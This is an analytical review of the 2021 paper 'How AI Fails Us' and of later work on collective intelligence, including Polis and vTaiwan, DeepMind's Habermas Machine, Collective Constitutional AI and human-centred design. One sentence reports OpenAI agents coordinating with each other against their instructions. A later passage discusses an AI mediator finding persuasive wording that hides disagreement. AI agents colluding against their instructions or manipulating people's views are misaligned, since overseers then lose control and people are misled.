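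However, the broader target of the paper's criticism includes systems that have little to do with general intelligence. "How AI Fails Us" draws much of its political evidence from social media feeds that maximise engagement, including Facebook's part in the genocide in Myanmar. These feeds aren't designed to match human workers. Siddarth and colleagues connect them to the pursuit of general intelligence through Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they optimise for it. They point out that clicks are a poor measure even of long-term profit, so greed alone cannot explain why companies maximise them. That is a fair criticism of how engineers choose what to optimise, but engineers with no interest in AGI make the same mistake.

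### How autonomy is supposed to lead to centralisation

The argument for the third commitment starts with the effects of judging a system by the intelligence it shows on its own. Any visible human contribution then weakens the claim that the system is intelligent, so developers have a reason to put as many resources as possible "inside the box" and to involve as few people as possible in building it. Those few people end up directing enormous sums. According to the paper, Microsoft invested $1 billion in one year, through OpenAI, in developing the language model GPT-3 with a staff of about 150, or nearly $7 million per employee. Siddarth and colleagues say that Soviet investment in 1975 was roughly the same per employee of Gosplan, the state planning agency.

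"How AI Fails Us" compares OpenAI's mission to Soviet planning, rewriting it as a promise that "universal central planning" will benefit humanity. Soviet planners failed partly because they could not see or use everything that local people knew. Siddarth and colleagues expect engineers who choose objectives for the whole world to fail in the same way, and to build their own values into the result.

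"How AI Fails Us" says in its introduction that applying the vision "necessarily implies" centralised decisions, but later calls centralisation a practical consequence. The later claim is weaker and easier to defend. A simpler explanation for centralisation is that only a few organisations can afford to train very large models. In that case, power would also become concentrated around a platform for public deliberation that ran on such a model. If the goal causes the concentration, funders should change the goal, but if the cost of training does, governments might do more by widening access to computing power.

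### Displaced and reinstated workers

In the forty years after 1930, workers across the developed world received about 70 per cent of national income, the highest and steadiest share on record. John Maynard Keynes had predicted in 1930 that automation would soon leave most workers without a productive role. Siddarth and colleagues use a method that Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo published in 2019 to explain what happened after the war and what went wrong later. The method divides technology's effect on labour's share of income into displacement, which lowers the share as machines take over tasks that people did, and reinstatement, which raises it as technology creates new tasks that people do better than machines.

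In the United States, displacement and reinstatement were largely in balance between 1947 and 1987, and labour's share held steady. The new tasks tended to favour people with limited education, who were also losing the most work to machines. Between 1987 and 2017, displacement sped up and reinstatement slowed. Labour's share fell, especially after 2000, and the new tasks favoured the highly educated. Productivity growth, which had been about twice its pre-war rate, halved. The paper's text dates the change to the mid-1970s, although its chart divides the period at 1987. In a later study, Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed 50 to 70 per cent of the rise in wage inequality to automation.

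Almost none of this automation used modern AI, as Siddarth and colleagues acknowledge. They say it relied on robotics, which they trace to an earlier generation of AI research in the 1980s. The connection is weak, since a factory owner who buys a welding robot to save on wages is not pursuing general intelligence. The data also end two years before GPT-2, so they can't show what language models will do to office work, or how much of the blame belongs to the AGI goal.

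The figures show that new tasks don't automatically replace the ones machines take over. In the American economy, new tasks kept pace with automation for forty years and then fell behind. Anyone who promises that AI will create as much work as it removes needs evidence beyond the fact that earlier technology once did. The figures are less decisive about causes. Siddarth and colleagues also list growing market power, weaker regulation and restrictive zoning. They say economists increasingly see the direction of technology as the main cause, but the estimate they cite comes from one of the paper's co-authors.

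"How AI Fails Us" also gives a theoretical reason not to aim for human parity. Improving a machine that is much worse than a person at a task helps its users without replacing anyone. Improving one that is much better makes the product cheaper, since the machine has already taken over the task. Near human level, each improvement moves work from people to machines, and the harm to workers cancels some of the gain if employers have power over wages or the tax system favours machines. Laboratories that aim for parity are therefore working where improvements are worth least.

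By the same reasoning, improvements become worth more again once machines are well past human level. AGI companies intend to surpass that level, so the argument counts against them mainly during the transition, although a worker who lost her job then would not get it back. The paper's example of good practice is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structure of proteins, made by DeepMind, one of the three laboratories the paper criticizes. DeepMind chose a problem at which computers already beat people, and the results help medical researchers.

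### Digital plurality

Siddarth and colleagues decline to name one correct alternative because, they argue, a single goal for the whole field would repeat the mistake. They propose digital plurality, meaning many different technologies that support cooperation among people with different aims, within the limits of human rights. In their view, these technologies should complement people and institutions instead of replacing them, and people should help choose goals as well as reach them. Separate, decentralised projects should also build on one another, which the paper calls mutualism.

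Much existing work departs only partly from the vision that the paper criticizes. In the paper's classification, most AI safety and AI ethics researchers accept that autonomous systems are coming and try to limit the harm. Drexler's services give up the human-like agent but keep autonomous machines. Copilot, a programming assistant that OpenAI helped develop, imitates a human skill but keeps the programmer involved. Siddarth and colleagues prefer projects that abandon the vision entirely, such as Wikipedia, Taiwan's online platforms for public deliberation, and eBird, to which volunteers in almost every country have contributed over a billion bird records.

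"How AI Fails Us" acknowledges that it cannot measure what collective intelligence projects achieve together. Its best single figure is an estimate that Wikipedia accounts for nearly half the value of all Google searches, on a budget several orders of magnitude smaller than Google's. The paper blames the lack of measures on research programmes that never tried to develop them. That may be right, but a funder still has to compare a deliberation platform with a language model whose developers can cite a long list of test scores.

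The paper seldom says who should carry out its recommendations. They can be divided up as follows.

| Who could act | What Siddarth and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|
| Funders | Move money from centralised general intelligence to many smaller approaches, and pay for public deliberation on whether a system's goals are the right ones |
| Researchers and developers | Design systems that support workers, involve the people affected, study what each technology did to jobs, and return results to the digital commons |
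| Regulators | Secure fair conditions and pay for people who supply data and labour, give communities a say and a share in models built from their data, and have companies report how their technology shifts economic and political power |

The reporting duty is the closest to something a legislature could pass. Companies would report shifts in power alongside the environmental, social and governance figures they already publish, but someone would first have to decide how to measure such shifts, which the paper doesn't do. Community control of data is practical when one group, such as a hospital's patients or the speakers of a small language, supplies most of the data. It is much harder for a model trained on the whole web, where a community may have written a tiny fraction of the text and have nobody to represent it.

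### Jordan's markets

Weyl took the idea further in *Plurality* (2024), a book he wrote with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and a community of contributors. Jordan took a more mathematical direction. In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025), he compares a language model to a culture rather than a person, because its users are indirectly dealing with the vast number of people whose writing went into it. He thinks a market is a better metaphor for the emerging systems than a chatbot or a secretary.

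The market metaphor draws attention to people as producers. Search engines used writers' work for free but sent them readers in return. A chatbot answers the reader's question directly, so the reader never visits the writer's site and the writer has less reason to publish. Jordan wants engineers to design the incentives along with the algorithm, by combining computer science with statistics, which deals with uncertainty, and economics, which deals with people who know and want different things.

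In one of his examples, a buyer must decide which products to put on the market. Suppliers know which of their products are poor but have no reason to say so. The buyer can offer them a contract based on an e-value, a number e calculated from test data such that

E[e | the product is poor] ≤ 1

The average value of e is at most 1 if the product is poor. As an invented example, suppose a supplier pays £10,000 to enter a trial, and a pass brings a licence worth £200,000. Here e is the value of the licence divided by the fee, so it is 20 after a pass and 0 after a failure. If a poor product has a 5 per cent chance of passing, its supplier can expect 0.05 × £200,000 = £10,000, which only covers the fee. The supplier of a product with an 80 per cent chance can expect £160,000, so only suppliers of good products can expect to gain by entering. Jordan and three co-authors proved in 2024 that contracts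 for this problem prevent suppliers from gaming the system if, and only if, their options can take this form.

This partly answers the paper's complaint about central planners. The buyer doesn't need to collect all the suppliers' knowledge, because the contract gives them a reason to use it. Jordan describes a similar role for local knowledge in science. AlphaFold is accurate overall but can be far too confident about unusual proteins, and a method called prediction-powered inference lets a laboratory correct the model's uncertainty estimates with its own measurements.

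Jordan's example of a working market is United Masters, a company that connects musicians with listeners and brands, and pays musicians when brands use their songs. It has signed more than 1.5 million musicians, but that number doesn't show how much they earn. Jordan sits on the company's board. The company also still designs and runs the market. Jordan describes what engineers should build much more precisely than the 2021 paper did, but he says less about who should own the result.

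### Which predictions held

The warning about concentration has held up well. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) were still warning that centralised ownership could let the owners of models take the benefits at other people's expense. The few companies that train the largest models also make many of the important decisions. OpenAI, for example, decided for itself to pause training in September. Many people will have welcomed the pause, but OpenAI can also decide when to resume.

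The paper's claim that the autonomous programme would be unproductive looks much weaker. As engineering, the programme has plainly produced useful systems, including coding agents. Siddarth and colleagues also expected different structures to be vastly better at different tasks. General-purpose language models have weakened that expectation, as they did Drexler's. In 2021 they cited Copilot as a move away from autonomy, but it was also a step towards agents that need programmers less. By Altman's account, developers now use models to build entire applications.

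It is harder to tell whether all this has made whole economies more productive. Acemoglu's position now sounds milder than the paper's. "It's not that you cannot get big productivity gains from automation," he told Fortune (2026), but he thinks they are harder to get than people assume. Machines have to be much cheaper or better than workers, and the cost of fitting them into a business can use up the gain. He still expects more from AI that lets workers offer things they could not offer before, much as podcasts expanded the demand for news. Current productivity figures can't settle the paper's claim that the money would have achieved more elsewhere, because that would require a comparison with research that nobody funded.

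### Autonomous agents that serve cooperation

People act autonomously and cooperate all the time, and an AI agent might too, but Siddarth and colleagues treat autonomy and cooperation as conflicting. If a town were arguing about a new road, an agent could work alone overnight to read 4,000 objections, find the points on which opponents agree and draft three compromises. Residents could then vote on the compromises, so the agent would have helped them decide collectively.

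Evans, one of the seven, has since moved towards this view. In their 2025 *Science* article, he, Farrell and their co-authors still argued that large models are not agents at all. They compared the models to writing, markets and bureaucracies, which summarise what many people know and let others use it, and said that talk of AGI distracts from the real problems. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) continued to call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. By then, in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) were describing a future in which billions of people work with even more AI agents. All three list a Google research team among their affiliations.

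Evans and colleagues report that a single reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1, gets better at hard problems by simulating a debate between perspectives that question and correct each other. When the researchers strengthened this debate, accuracy rose. Developers had not trained the models to debate, but the models did it more when rewarded only for correct answers. Evans and colleagues conclude that even machine intelligence is social, and that developers should put as much effort into institutions for agents as into the agents themselves. They want AI systems to have roles like those in a court, where the roles of judge, attorney and jury matter more than who fills them. For example, a labour department's AI might check a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination.

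These findings support the 2021 claim that good reasoning is a social process, but they undermine Siddarth and colleagues' expectation that a social view of intelligence would lead away from centralised systems. If a debate can take place inside one model on one company's computers, intelligence can be social while its ownership stays just as concentrated. The simulated debate also lacks much of what makes cooperation difficult among people, such as the prospect of losing a garden to the road if the vote goes the wrong way.

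Agents that cooperate with each other may still not cooperate with people. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents coordinated with each other against their instructions. Evans and colleagues insist that humans will remain in the loop, but they expect eight billion people to deal with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions. People could therefore have a role in every institution but make only a tiny share of the decisions.

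This reply weakens the paper's objection to autonomy more than its principle of participation, which is about whether people help set the goals, however long a machine works unsupervised. A town buying the agent for its road dispute could apply the principle through a contract that lets residents choose the question, trace each point in the summary to the objections behind it, and reject all three drafts.

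## Collective intelligence tried out in government and in model training

Siddarth and colleagues cited Taiwan's online consultations as an example of the technology they wanted funders to support. The consultations are one of three well-documented trials of collective intelligence, the ability of a group of people, or of people and machines, to solve problems or make good decisions together. In another, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a language model to draft statements that people with opposing views could accept. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project then ran the third, in which about a thousand Americans helped write the rules for a chatbot.

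### From votes to points of agreement

At a hackathon in December 2014, Jaclyn Tsai, a minister in Taiwan's government, asked volunteers to create a platform where the entire nation could discuss policy, according to Participedia. The volunteers, from a community of activist programmers called g0v, built vTaiwan. It takes an issue through four stages, which g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page* lists as proposal, opinion, reflection and legislation. To collect opinions, vTaiwan used Polis, an open-source program first developed in 2012.

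Polis shows participants one short statement at a time, and they agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements for others to vote on, but they can't reply to anyone. According to its developers (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021, *Polis*), the program puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, scoring agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. If someone never saw a statement, it fills the gap with the average of the other votes on it. It then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map, on which people who voted alike are close together, and divides the participants into two to five opinion groups.

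Suppose, as an invented example, that six people vote on three statements about ride-hailing.

| Participant | Any car owner may carry paying passengers | Only licensed taxis may carry paying passengers | Every paying passenger must be insured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| Ben | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| Chloe | Agree | Disagree | Pass |
| Dev | Agree | Disagree | Pass |
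| Eve | Disagree | Agree | Agree |
| Finn | Disagree | Agree | Agree |

Ann, Ben, Chloe and Dev form one group, and Eve and Finn form the other. Four people agree that any car owner may carry passengers, and four agree that passengers must be insured, so a simple count can't separate the two statements. Polis also calculates a group-aware consensus score, which multiplies together the estimated support in each group:

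C = ∏ (1 + agree votes in group g) / (2 + all votes in group g), over all groups g

The added 1 and 2 make the estimate one half for a group that has not voted yet. For the statement about car owners, the estimates are 5/6 in the larger group and 1/4 in the smaller one, and their product is 0.21. For insurance they are 3/6 and 3/4, which gives 0.38. Insurance therefore ranks higher, although half of the larger group passed on it. A large group can't move a statement to the top by numbers alone, because strong opposition in any other group lowers the product.

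### The ride-hailing case

vTaiwan held an early consultation on whether UberX, the Uber service in which people carry passengers in their own cars, should follow the same laws as taxis and car-rental firms. The organisers asked people to begin their statements with "I feel" and explained on the consultation page, *UberX 自用車載客*, that they wanted to find different groups and shared opinions, not count heads. They promised to ask the transport ministry for a response. By g0v's count, more than 4,000 people took part over four weeks and set the agenda for an open meeting.

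The dispute went on for years. In August 2016 the head of a taxi drivers' union, who was filing charges against Uber's local manager, complained to the Taipei Times (2016) that the government had done nothing in the four years since the company arrived. That December the cabinet agreed to raise the maximum fine from NT$150,000 to NT$25 million, which Fortune (2016) reported would be the highest in the world. Uber said the decision was rushed and made without consultation. The vTaiwan survey had asked which laws should apply to the service but did not ask how large the fines should be.

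By Uber's account, the government regulated the industry in 2017, and the company then operated through rental-car firms. Two years later, the ministry proposed making Uber choose between being a rental company and a taxi company. After a 60-day consultation, while the ministry still had comments to review, an official told the Taipei Times (2019) that "our directive remains unchanged". When the rule passed, Uber accused the ministry of ignoring 7,000 public comments. Uber had an interest in saying so, but the official's remark suggests that the ministry had already made up its mind.

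The organisers list the regulation of Uber among vTaiwan's accomplishments. The survey may well have influenced the rules, but so may the taxi drivers, the courts and Uber's lobbying, and we can't separate their effects using the sequence of events. The people who ran the process also wrote much of its history. For example, Audrey Tang co-wrote *vTaiwan*, the study by Hsiao, Lin and colleagues that researchers often cite on the case.

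vTaiwan's overall record is also less clear than its reputation. According to g0v, the process had handled 26 cases by the end of February 2018, and 80 per cent of them had led to "some decisive government action". This is sometimes retold as 26 pieces of legislation, as in Yang and Bachmann (2025), in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms*. But g0v was counting cases, and government action can mean much less than a law. The process did sometimes move fast. After a discussion of closely held companies opened one February, the government sent a draft act to the legislature on 1 May.

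More recent uses have been smaller. In December 2024, vTaiwan and the Taiwan Network Information Center held a consultation on what Taiwan's planned basic law on AI should cover. Yang and Bachmann report that 104 people voted online and 44 attended a workshop, where the organisers used a Polis map to pick out divisive statements and then tracked how opinions changed during the discussion. Such a workshop can raise points that officials have missed, but it can't show what the Taiwanese public thinks.

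Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, found Polis conversations held by local and national governments in Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. The newest government versions include one for Britain's Department for Education, dated 2025–2026, and one that Hawaii's state government used in 2025 to plan economic recovery.

### How far to trust the map

Gelauff analysed 119 Polis conversations with at least 100 voters each and shows that the opinion groups in a Polis report depend partly on the software and the organiser, though officials and journalists often present them as a discovery about the public. Polis always looks for at least two groups, so it isn't designed to find a single one. As votes arrive, it also bases each new grouping on the previous one, and it doesn't save the steps in between. When Gelauff grouped the final votes from scratch, the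 number of groups matched the reported number in only 70 of 112 conversations. Neither number is necessarily right, but a result that changes with the order of calculation is a weak basis for advising ministers on how many camps the public is divided into.

Participants also see different parts of the conversation. Where organisers accepted new statements freely, the typical participant voted on only 15 per cent of those available, so most of that person's row in the table is averages of other people's votes. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (Grossi, 2026) adds that the technique Polis uses to draw the map was not designed for yes-or-no data.

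Polis gives priority to statements that voters have supported. With everything else equal, a statement that all ten voters supported gets 121 times the priority of one that all ten opposed. This is a sensible way to find common ground quickly, but people spend less time on proposals they would reject. For more than a year, until July 2026, a bug made the program choose statements with equal probability instead. Gelauff could discover the bug because the code is open. An agency using a private company's software might never learn of a similar fault.

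A statement that wins support across groups is still worth a minister's attention, however many groups there are. But Polis may not be the best way to summarise the votes. In a randomised trial that Gelauff cites, Venkat (2024) showed summaries made by different algorithms to a nationally representative sample. People felt better represented by a summary based on voting theory than by the Polis summary.

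### An election among drafts

Polis can rank the statements that participants write, but it can't combine two of them into a better one. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system that can, and described it in *Science* in 2024. They called it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who stressed how people reach understanding by communicating. The team explains the procedure and its limits in a later paper, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*

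1. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafts a set of possible group statements, for instance 32 of them.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the drafts.
4. A ranked-choice voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the system shows the group the leading drafts.
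5. The members rank these themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to draft and select revised statements in the same way.
6. The members rank the revised statements and then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The whole round takes about 15 minutes. The researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, and found that the simulated election contributed most to support for the statements.

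The counting rule in that election is a political choice. Suppose four members of a group rate draft X at 9 out of 10 and the fifth rates it at 1, while all five rate draft Y at 6. X wins by 7.4 to 6 if the rule maximises the average rating, but Y wins by 6 to 1 if it protects the least satisfied member. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead of ratings, partly because people could gain influence by exaggerating their ratings. With rankings, X wins by four votes to one. The designers can change the rule to give minorities more weight, and anyone using the system in public would have to say which rule they had chosen.

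*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, a 2026 review paper, reports that more than 56 per cent of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. Participants judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and fairer. The machine took seconds, while the people acting as mediators took several minutes. Groups ended up less divided than they had started, and *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that participants' views converged more than in discussions without a mediator. The first statements weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave minority views somewhat more than their share.

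*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes the 5,734 British people who took part in April and May 2023 as a representative sample. The DeepMind team, however, reports training the system on a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit, which included too few over-65s. The team then repeated the experiment with a demographically representative group, whose members' views moved closer together on certain topics. That replication is encouraging, but the same team carried it out, and the tests involved small groups with no decision to make. Tessler and colleagues say the method needs testing in real settings.

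They also expect difficulties with larger groups. A statement that 1,000 people can endorse may have almost no content, and no one could easily check whether the model had invented some of the opinions behind it. They propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the results ten at a time, first into ten statements and then into one. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, but they would still have to find the time to read and respond. *Habermolt* (2026) sees this as the real limit and proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but people who take no part in the discussion have no chance to change their minds.

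Some critics object to aiming for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises an argument by Volpe (2025) that Habermas never wanted people to organise a discussion around producing consensus. People can deliberate well and still disagree, perhaps with a better understanding of why. The participants in the experiments also never spoke to each other. That protected them from social pressure, but Tessler and colleagues accept that it gave them little chance to build trust. Trust matters more for neighbours who have to live with a decision than for strangers agreeing on a text.

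### Rules written by a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with Constitutional AI, a method in which the developer writes principles and the model learns to prefer answers that fit them. Anthropic's staff had written the principles, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried letting the public write them instead. The team came from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project and included Divya Siddarth, lead author of "How AI Fails Us".

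The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region. They started a Polis conversation with 21 statements, seven based on Anthropic's existing principles. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicate, nonsensical, abusive and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

The researchers chose among these by their group-aware consensus scores. They counted 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they had the same number. The lowest qualifying score was 0.723, which means about 85 per cent support in each of the two opinion groups if support was equal. A legal paper, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), calls the process a kind of majority rule. That is broadly fair, although a statement needed much more than a bare majority in both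 groups. It would not have needed support from a small minority that Polis did not identify as a group.

The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by about half. It put more weight on objectivity and impartiality, and on being easy to understand and accessible to people with disabilities. It also tended, more than Anthropic's did, to describe what the model should do rather than what it should avoid.

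Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, so they could attribute any difference in behaviour to the rules.

- The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics.
- On a test of stereotyping, the public's model showed less bias on all nine dimensions, with an especially large improvement on disability.
- Human raters found the two about equally helpful, but rated Anthropic's version slightly better on harmlessness, by a margin that was only just statistically significant.
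- The public's model reflected the opinions of every political group slightly less well, by two or three percentage points. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions.

In conversation, the public's model was more likely to answer controversial questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists accept that the landing was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's rules refused to answer.

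These results show that public input can change a model without making it less capable. They don't show that the model followed the public's principles, because Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether it followed each one. A year later, *C3AI* (2025) still described this question as uninvestigated. Agreeing on principles may also have been easier than agreeing on how to apply them when they conflict. Most people want a chatbot to be honest and helpful, but fewer would agree on what it should do when honesty hurts someone. The researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. By choosing the statements with the widest support, they also filtered out many of the disputes that a public process might most usefully have settled.

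### Who takes part, and who decides

Huang and colleagues tried harder than most organisers to recruit a cross-section of the public, but they excluded people who had never heard of generative AI, because pilot runs without that filter had produced poor data. AI may affect those people too. Most Polis conversations are open to anyone who receives the link. The largest in Gelauff's collection, with more than 33,000 participants, was among early supporters of Aufstehen, a German left-wing movement. Governments can get a more representative group by inviting people at random and paying them, but the group will be smaller. Even then, some people may stay away because of the technology. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* warns that certain groups are much less willing to accept AI as a mediator.

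A representative group may still have no power. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, distinguishes giving people a voice from giving them a decision right, such as the right to pause a release or to receive a reply from a named official. The UberX participants had a voice and the promise of a request to the ministry. Huang and colleagues' participants influenced an experimental model, but the experiment did not cover how Anthropic makes decisions as a company.

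Giving participants only weak powers is sometimes appropriate. Letting 104 self-selected voters bind Taiwan's legislature on AI would be hard to defend. But participants can hold a defined power over a limited matter. Yang and Bachmann describe a case in Winterthur, Switzerland, where organisers invited 300 randomly chosen residents and 37 agreed to decide which cultural projects to fund. The residents awarded CHF 381,500 to 35 projects without using a language model. They allocated half the money by a method that gives each voter an equal share of the budget to spend only on projects that the voter supports, and the other half by discussion.

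Mushkani's main objection is to the categories in which organisers collect people's preferences. In one of Mushkani's projects, people proposed 634 concepts for judging public spaces, and workshops reduced them to six criteria, including safety and inclusivity. The researchers then used 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images to train an image generator. People preferred the trained generator's pictures more often than the original's, but they often had no preference. That could mean that the images were equally good, that a picture could not show what mattered, or that people disagreed about what "inclusive" meant, and training on which image won does not distinguish between these explanations.

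Huang and colleagues' moderators faced a similar problem when participants wrote that the AI should report illegal activity. They removed the statement because a constitution can't give a model that ability, which was a reasonable technical decision but left no way to record what those participants wanted. The organisers of the UberX consultation likewise framed their question as one about which laws Uber should obey. Every consultation has to start with some question, and Mushkani doesn't claim that these methods fail. The practical remedy is to let participants challenge the question and the categories early, and to publish what the moderators removed. The evidence for Mushkani's wider framework is thin. It comes from expert interviews and Mushkani's own projects, and no one has yet tested whether following the framework leads to better decisions.

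Persuasion is a separate danger. The Habermas Machine selects the statements it predicts people will endorse, which is close to the scoring rule Drexler warned against, in which an adviser gains by making its advice attractive. A model good enough at this could find wording that hides a disagreement instead of resolving it. Tessler and colleagues found no link between bias in the machine's statements and changes in participants' beliefs. That is reassuring about the system they tested, but it was built on Chinchilla, a language model they call dated, and the result is weaker evidence about a more persuasive successor. They also warn that an AI coach that builds rapport with individual participants would add to the risk of manipulation.

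Someone could also manipulate the votes. Polis is built for easy access and usually recognises people only by a browser cookie, so anyone who clears it can vote again. Gelauff excluded two conversations because of doubts about the integrity of their votes. AI agents that can operate a browser will make such cheating easier, and a government that gives a consultation real power will need to verify voters' identities.

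### What a government could use now

The Habermas Machine and Collective Constitutional AI both depend on large general models, so they are poor examples of digital plurality as an alternative to the companies building those models. They do show that such models can serve the purposes of digital plurality. A government using them could end up relying on an AI company to mediate a debate about how to regulate AI companies. In the DeepMind tests, however, the old, specially trained Chinchilla model predicted people's preferences better than a much larger off-the-shelf model. A public body might therefore avoid this dependence by running a modest model itself, if it collects suitable training data.

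Polis is the easiest of the three to adopt, because a ministry can host it without buying a language model or passing a law. Gelauff's findings suggest that the ministry should decide in advance which statements to accept, record every rejection, and reanalyse all the votes at the end. It could also commit to answering each widely supported statement by a fixed date, with reasons for any it rejects. Such a commitment would have given the UberX participants a promise to hold the government to.

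The Habermas Machine is further from official use. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a human mediator could use it to produce drafts, then edit them before the group sees them. A council could try this at a citizens' assembly where members also meet in person, and compare the results with those of an assembly without it.

Collective Constitutional AI gives a government less direct control, because a company decides which rules its models follow. But a public agency buying a chatbot for benefit claimants could ask a random sample of them to help write the chatbot's instructions, then include those instructions in the contract. The agency would also have to test whether the chatbot followed them, which Huang and colleagues could not yet do. Claimants would still have a reason to take part if far more capable systems arrived, because the chatbot's answers would still affect them.

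## Human-centred design and the evidence on people working with AI

A benefits chatbot could follow every rule that claimants wrote for it and still give the clerk who uses it no way to correct its mistakes. Human-centred AI means AI designed around human needs and control, so it concerns how a system works with the person using it. Its advocates mostly work in human-computer interaction, the field closest to Licklider's and Engelbart's hopes. Their case is partly supported and partly complicated by hundreds of experiments that compare people working with AI to people working alone, some of which also test the AI by itself.

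### Automation and control as two scales

In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank defined ten levels of automation. At the first, the computer offers no assistance. At the fifth, it carries out a suggestion if a person approves, and at the tenth it decides everything and ignores the person. The car industry's six levels of self-driving follow the same logic, in which more automation means less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) argued that this single scale, which he had repeated in his own textbooks, had misled designers.

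He proposed two scales, one for how much the computer does and one for how much control the person has, and advised designers to aim high on both for most complex tasks. A phone camera scores high on both. It sets the aperture, finds the focus and compensates for shaky hands, while the photographer previews the picture and can touch the screen to move the focus. An airbag is highly automated and gives the driver no control, which is right because nobody has time to decide anything during a crash. A piano is the reverse, since people play it for the satisfaction of doing it themselves.

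Shneiderman showed what this changes for a designer by working through four versions of a hospital device that gives patients pain relief.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and a lock prevents another for 6 to 10 minutes | The patient squeezes a trigger, the device works out a safe dose from sensors and medical data, and hospital staff monitor hundreds of devices |
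| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount | The device chooses every dose from the time of day, activity and body sensors |

With two scales, a designer can look for a device that calculates the dose and still lets the patient ask for it, where a designer with a single scale would see only a choice between the trigger and the fully automatic device. The patient's request matters because the sensors can't measure how much pain someone feels. Shneiderman would also have the device explain why it limits the medicine.

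Designers can go wrong by giving people too little control or too much. Boeing's engineers fitted the 737 MAX with flight software that relied on a single sensor, and they believed the software could not fail. The manual did not mention it, and pilots had no training in switching it off. Pilots can also make fatal mistakes, so aircraft have a lock that stops them from engaging reverse thrust until a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. Shneiderman generally advises designers to show people continuously what the machine is doing, make actions quick and reversible, and keep detailed records for investigators.

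Automation and human control are easy to separate in a camera because the photographer chooses the subject and the camera handles the optics. They are harder to separate when an agent drafts a legal brief, because deciding which argument to put first is a step in producing the document and also much of what the lawyer is paid to judge. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a 2026 review, rates a fully autonomous autopilot for writing high on automation and low on control, and an "intelligent teammate" that keeps interrupting the writer low on both. A tool that did well on both would have to identify which of its many small choices the writer cares about, and these differ between writers.

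### Users and co-designers

Elmqvist and colleagues, mostly at Aarhus University in Denmark, think that human-centred AI of this kind leaves out politics. They say its designers try to make systems usable and reliable, but treat people as end-users rather than co-designers and don't address who should control AI or for whose benefit.

Participatory design began in the late 1970s, when Scandinavian researchers and trade unions started joint projects because they feared that computers would replace skilled workers or make their skills unnecessary. The researchers wanted technology to be a tool for skilled workers, not a system that workers had to fit into. The approach requires designers to learn the work from the people who do it, and workers to learn what the technology could do. The two groups then consider several possible futures before choosing one. Supporters of participatory design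 see design as a conflict of interests as well as a search for a good product, and they aim to strengthen groups of workers, not only individuals.

LEGO's quality inspectors must measure bricks at exact points, and many of their errors came from parts that are almost symmetrical. Researchers showed them several ways AI could guide the measuring. The inspectors rejected augmented-reality glasses and favoured ordinary displays, so the team eventually built a screen into the table. A camera recognises the brick and how it is lying, and arrows show where to measure. The inspectors then had less need to look things up or call a supervisor. They had real influence on the tool, but the researchers alone chose the AI methods, and Elmqvist and colleagues concede that the project had no deep democratic aspect.

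A weather start-up similarly gave farmers a say. Its forecasts showed probabilities, which made the maps look blurred, and the company learned that farmers might take the blur as a sign of a worse forecast. It redesigned the maps as a compromise and put a farmer on its advisory board, but it kept ownership of the weather stations and the data they collect on farmers' land.

People may not know in advance which parts of their work they want to hand over. When pairs of professional designers tried a prototype that generated visual concepts, they welcomed its suggestions during fast brainstorming but consistently preferred to work without it when choosing and refining an idea. A survey before the trial might have missed this difference, and a manager who had bought the tool to speed up the whole process would have misjudged where the designers wanted its help.

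These cases illustrate the approach but don't test it, because Elmqvist and colleagues chose projects that at least one of them knew well, and the projects had no comparison groups. They also accept that communities cannot realistically take part in training the largest models, which can cost more than a billion dollars, so they concentrate on systems that others build on top of those models. Workers could therefore have a say in how a hospital adapts a model but not in what the model learned. Elmqvist and colleagues conclude that single projects are too fragile, and that unions and professional associations have to negotiate over data, ownership and standards, since participation otherwise depends on the goodwill of whoever runs the workshop.

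### Agents built for joint work

Most current AI agents give people little chance to take part while the agents work. In October 2026, the economist Unger and the computer scientist Narayanan published a research agenda for changing this. They think that too much AI research aims at automation and that engineers have neglected the technical problems of people and AI working together, though they don't oppose automation in general.

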